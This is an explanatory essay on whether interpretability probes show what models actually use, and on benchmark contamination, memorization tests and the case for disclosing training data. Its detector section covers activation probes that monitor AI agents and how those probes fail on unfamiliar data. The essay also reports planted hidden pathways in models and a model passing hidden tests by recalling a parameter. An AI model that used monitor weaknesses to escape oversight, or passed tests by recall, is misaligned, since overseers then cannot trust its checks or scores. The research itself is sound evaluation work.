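Sometimes a model uses only part of what a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split what a truthfulness probe read in Google's Gemma-2-9B into separate features. Only about 12 percent of the probe's top features were also among those the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive to. Deleting these shared features changed 13 to 27 percent of answers, while deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and deleting random ones changed 1 percent. The contrast shrank to 12.2 percent against 8.5 when the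 team chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

A low probing score also does not prove that information is unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects, in which some middle-layer states affect the count even though a linear probe can hardly read the count from them.

### When interventions mislead

Changing a model's internal state can put it in a condition that no real input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of natural states that all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a state 1.41 from the center, outside the circle. They found that three common methods produce unnatural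 states in practice. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if the unnatural state activates a pathway that the model never normally uses, because the expected answer can then appear for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. When a method searched for effective interventions on a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of its successes worked mainly through planted pathways of the more detectable kinds. Emneby and colleagues used the same type of search as their causal reference point, so their benchmark for faithfulness is also open to some doubt.

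It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one grammar task, but only when they excluded the directions containing the genuine signal from the search. Their check can also miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range.

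In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if they place no limit on how complex the mapping may be. This resembles the problem Hewitt and Liang identified, that a powerful enough classifier can learn the task itself. Causal tests give better evidence than probing scores that a model uses information, but they also depend on assumptions about how the model stores it.

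### Detectors and explanations

The evidence a probe needs depends on its purpose. A probe that flags dangerous requests needs to predict reliably on new data, which it can do even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Using a probe to explain why a model gave an answer requires evidence that the information affected that answer.

Probes can work well as detectors and take little compute to run. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data that differed from the training data. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes were an effective addition to ordinary text classifiers for spotting attempts to use Google's model for cyberattacks.

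Detectors tend to be less reliable on data that differs from their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes this as a problem that remains difficult for both probes and text classifiers. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems scored only 0.63 on another, even with the same model. Developers therefore need to test a detector on the kinds of input it will receive in use, and test it again when those change.

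Good detection doesn't explain a model's behaviour. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of probes that monitor AI agents, treats improved prediction from internal states as evidence of predictive value only, not of a causal state. It also cites a monitor that scored 0.94 but could make agents less successful when its output led to an intervention. A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour by editing what a probe has found needs to test the edit itself.

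## Memorized text and access to training data

A model can also get a benchmark question right because the question and its answer were in its training data, and the score won't show it. Suppose a model scores 85 percent, a share s of the questions were in its training data, and it remembers the answers to all of those. Its accuracy p on the other questions then follows from:

0.85 = s + (1 − s)p

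Three models can each score 85 percent on a benchmark but differ in how well they answer questions they haven't seen. If each model correctly answers every question that was in its training data, the one with no overlap gets 85 percent of unseen questions right. The one trained on half of the benchmark questions gets 70 percent of the unseen ones right, and the one trained on 70 percent of them gets 50 percent. Telling the models apart requires knowing how many of the questions were in their training data, but companies that sell access to language models rarely release the data outsiders would need to work this out.

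### Hiding words that are hard to guess

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, developed a test for memorized text that needs only a model's answers. It relies on surprisal, a measure of how hard a word is to guess:

I(wₜ) = −log P(wₜ | w₍<t₎)

Here wₜ is the word at position t and w₍<t₎ stands for the words before it. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. A model that restores a missing word as improbable as the second has probably seen the passage before.

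Since the companies don't reveal their models' word probabilities, the team used a small model, BERT, to find words that are hard to guess. They then hid these words one at a time and asked the target model to fill each gap. In one example, someone taps on a front door and two people sit still "with our radar humming", where few readers would guess "radar". In some experiments the team also discarded any word that other small models could guess correctly.

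For fiction, Ravichander and her colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the model restored at least two hidden words that were hard to guess. They used about 8,000 excerpts, half from popular books that the models probably knew and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. When they hid characters' names, 82.2 percent of the passages they flagged for GPT-4 came from the popular books (the test's precision), and they flagged 75.3 percent of all the passages from those books (its recall). The usual method, which gives a model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the original, had a precision of 56.8 percent and a recall of 63.6 percent.

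The precision depends on half of the passages coming from known books. If only one in ten did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 34 percent, so most accusations would be false.

Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of books also differ in date and fame. A model could fill in "Ahab" after reading only essays about *Moby-Dick*. The difference between the groups is a dataset artifact like those Ravichander's other papers find in benchmarks, and it may make the test look better than it is.

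News articles were harder to identify. The team mixed 100 articles that the New York Times had submitted as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI with 100 newer ones from CNN. The most precise version of the test flagged 20 articles for GPT-4, 14 of them from the Times. Asking the model to continue the articles did slightly worse than chance for GPT-4, but it worked better than hiding words for the older GPT-3.5.

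### Looking for benchmarks

To check that the method could detect contamination, Ravichander and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions too new to have been in its original training data. The share of hidden words it restored rose from 16.96 to 89.51 percent. A rival method showed a smaller rise, from 38.84 to 88.84 percent. Before this training, the model could already guess about one in six of these supposedly hard words without having seen the text. Discarding the words that a small model could restore lowered the starting figure from 16.96 to 6.59 percent.

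They then tested two real benchmarks. For CommonsenseQA, they found largely no evidence of contamination in any of the three models they studied. For ARC, a set of school science questions, they found slight evidence with GPT-4, which restored 7 of the 51 filtered words (13.73 percent). GPT-4's correct answers on ARC included "photosynthesis" in "Which of these is produced during ___?", which anyone who has taken a biology class might guess.

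These results give little evidence that memorization explains those models' scores on the two benchmarks. They don't rule it out, because the method finds only text that a model can restore word for word. Training a model directly on a benchmark probably leaves a much stronger trace than one copy of a question on a web page.

Researchers who have the training data can search it for test examples. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which Ravichander co-authored, looked for 82 test sets in four open collections of training text and did not find 67 of them. But one collection, RedPajama, contained more than half of the examples in each of eight test sets, and every example in COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects. The search counted an example as present if its inputs appeared together in one document, so the answers may have been missing.

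*Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that another web collection contained 32.6 percent of the harder ARC questions and 27.7 percent of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. These figures are compatible with the slight traces of ARC in GPT-4, because outsiders don't know whether OpenAI used those web pages, and a model can train on a question without retaining its wording.

To test whether contamination raises scores, researchers add benchmark items to the training data and compare the results. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews several such experiments and concludes that models do use the items. In one of them, the effect was stronger for larger models and for items repeated more often.

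### Right answers without the question

Memorization is also an obvious possible explanation when a model correctly answers a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. Llama 2 chose correctly 58.5 percent of the time on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options per question.

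A model trained on the test might remember that the answer was C. To check for this, Balepur and colleagues showed the models the question with four identical copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options, and asked for the letter. A model that didn't remember the item could only guess. The models beat the baseline only once, and by a small margin. This check would miss a model that remembered the text of the right answer but not its letter.

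The models seemed instead to compare the options with one another, as a person might pick the only even number in a list of odd ones. Llama 2 could sometimes work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues examined 43 ARC items for which Llama 2 invented an answerable question and then chose the right option. In 42 percent of these, its question meant the same as the original. A model can therefore score well without the question by using a crude shortcut or by making an impressive inference.

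### Memorization in newer models

The models in these two studies are now old, but later ones also memorize text, sometimes a great deal of it. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) studied 200 books and found that the amount memorized varied enormously with the model and the book. In extreme cases they could extract a whole book nearly word for word. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O’Reilly and Strauss (2025) found that GPT-4o could often recognize passages from paywalled technical books, with an AUROC of 0.82. Tim O'Reilly, a co-author, founded the company that publishes those books.

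Models can also memorize parts of benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a test built from real bug fixes in public software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task text for some of the tasks.

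OpenAI also found a case where recall seems to have helped a model pass. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter named "edit_only", which was not in the task description. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter in its written reasoning, apparently from the software's release notes. A good programmer who had never seen the notes would probably have failed the tests.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports far more extensive copying in base models, which developers have not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the right answers. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. It recited 96.3 percent of HumanEval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1 percent.

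When the researchers marked every recited item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first to last of four models. The penalized score is a poor measure of skill, because a model that recites 96.3 percent of HumanEval can't score above 3.7 percent under this rule, however well it programs. Readers can instead use the published figures to compare the items that ERNIE recited with the rest.

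| Benchmark | Items recited (%) | Accuracy on recited items (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4 | 99 | 97 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1 | 92 | 86 |

ERNIE did almost as well on the items it did not recite. Perhaps it has the skills and memorization added little. Or perhaps the remaining items were in its training data too, and it learned the answers without being able to recite the questions. Only Baidu could check. ERNIE also recited 34.6 percent of the main GPQA set, the benchmark that Ravichander and colleagues had chosen because it was too new for the models to have seen.

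Contamination matters less for comparing models if it helps them all equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 models on original benchmark questions and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate, attributing "a substantial fraction" of performance on MMLU to memorized content. Both could be right, because a ranking can stay the same even when every score in it is too high. But Xiao and Cheng tested old models such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and ERNIE shows that a newer model can be much more contaminated than its rivals.

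### Problems nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that AI systems do more than recall comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

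Benchmark answers can leak into training data, but an open problem has no known answer to leak. Somebody might have published a forgotten solution to one of the 372 problems, but forgotten solutions can't plausibly account for most of them, let alone for the Erdős result. The proofs therefore refute the view that language models can only repeat their training data, and show that some systems have mathematical abilities that contamination can't explain.

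The proofs don't show that any particular benchmark score is sound. ERNIE's score on GSM8K is no more trustworthy because a different company's model proved something new. The proofs are also little evidence of reliability. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. That is astonishing for open problems, but a list of successes can't show how often a model succeeds on a given kind of task, which is what a benchmark is supposed to estimate.

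Recall and reasoning also work together. A new proof draws on known theorems and methods, which a model has to learn from its training data just as a mathematician learns them from books. Memorization therefore doesn't always count against a model, but it does undermine a score when the test is meant to measure something other than recall.

### Three levels of access

The 2025 memorization study calls the lack of documentation about training data "a major obstacle for model auditing". It supports letting outsiders check models for contamination and misuse of data, and giving people whose writing ends up in the data more say over it. How much outsiders can check depends on what a company shares with them.

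The least demanding option is a published summary of the training data, which the European Union's AI Act requires from companies that provide general-purpose models. A publisher can learn from a summary which kinds of sources a company used, but it is of little use for detecting contamination. A researcher who knows that a company trained on a large web crawl still doesn't know whether question 343 of a benchmark was on one of the pages.

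With a searchable copy of the data, researchers can answer that question directly, at least for exact copies. Paraphrases and translations are harder to find. Searching public collections is a poor substitute for searching the company's own data. *Infini-gram mini* found relatively little of HumanEval and GSM8K in web collections, yet ERNIE reproduced most of both.

Without either, researchers have to infer the training data from a model's outputs, as the hidden-word test does. This needs no cooperation from the company, but it misses any text the model has not memorized. Companies can also train models to stop reproducing text. By May 2024, GPT-4 no longer repeated the Times articles word for word, as it had in the newspaper's evidence.

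Existing methods can also flag texts that were never in the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, point out that these methods usually classify each text separately and don't limit the share of false positives among the flagged texts. Their method limits this share, but it needs a set of texts that the model has certainly not seen. The comparison with 2023 novels shows how hard it is to find such texts that don't also differ in other ways.

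A company could help a good deal by revealing the probabilities its model gives to words, even without sharing its training data. Llama 2's probabilities are available, and in the fiction experiment the best method that used them had a precision of 99.5 percent, compared with 64.9 percent for hiding improbable words at about the same low recall.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies have commercial reasons to refuse access to their training data. The data is one of the most valuable parts of a model, and publishing it would show competitors how to build a similar one. Letting approved auditors search the data without downloading it would partly address this concern, though search results could still reveal which sources a company values.

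Privacy is a better argument against full publication. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues estimated that one web collection, mC4-en, contained about 200 million email addresses. Many of these addresses were already public, but a search tool makes them easier to find. An auditor checking for benchmark questions doesn't need to see the addresses.

Companies also face the risk of lawsuits. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending cases over generative AI and copyright. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases. If the prediction is correct, studies of memorization could become evidence, and a company that opened its data would help its opponents.

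OpenAI argues in one of these cases that its models rarely copy. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. That figure measures what the models produce in ordinary use. They could still have memorized much more text, which a researcher could extract with the right prompts.

A different objection is that disclosure laws can be impossible to comply with. Writing in Techdirt in June 2026, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticized a California bill that would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against, and argues that the burden would favor the largest companies. This is a strong objection to the bill,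 but it is a weak reason to oppose making training data searchable, because a researcher looking for a benchmark question doesn't need to know who owns it.

### New and secret questions

Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by writing questions that no model has seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates new problems automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed missing parts of these problems much less often than missing parts of existing benchmarks, which is good evidence that the models had not memorized the new problems. The problems may still be less demanding than ones written by people, as the generated versions of CondaQA and DROP were.

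Once new benchmark questions are public, models can be trained on them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified and at first found much less contamination in it. OpenAI later reported that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The increase could come from better programming ability, exposure to the tasks, or both.

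Benchmark questions stay useful longer if they are kept secret. Epoch AI's comparison on its own office work used secret tasks, and OpenAI now favors tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. Such tests are expensive, and outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. When OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, it found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Three experts had reviewed each task before its release, and the tasks had then been public for over a year.
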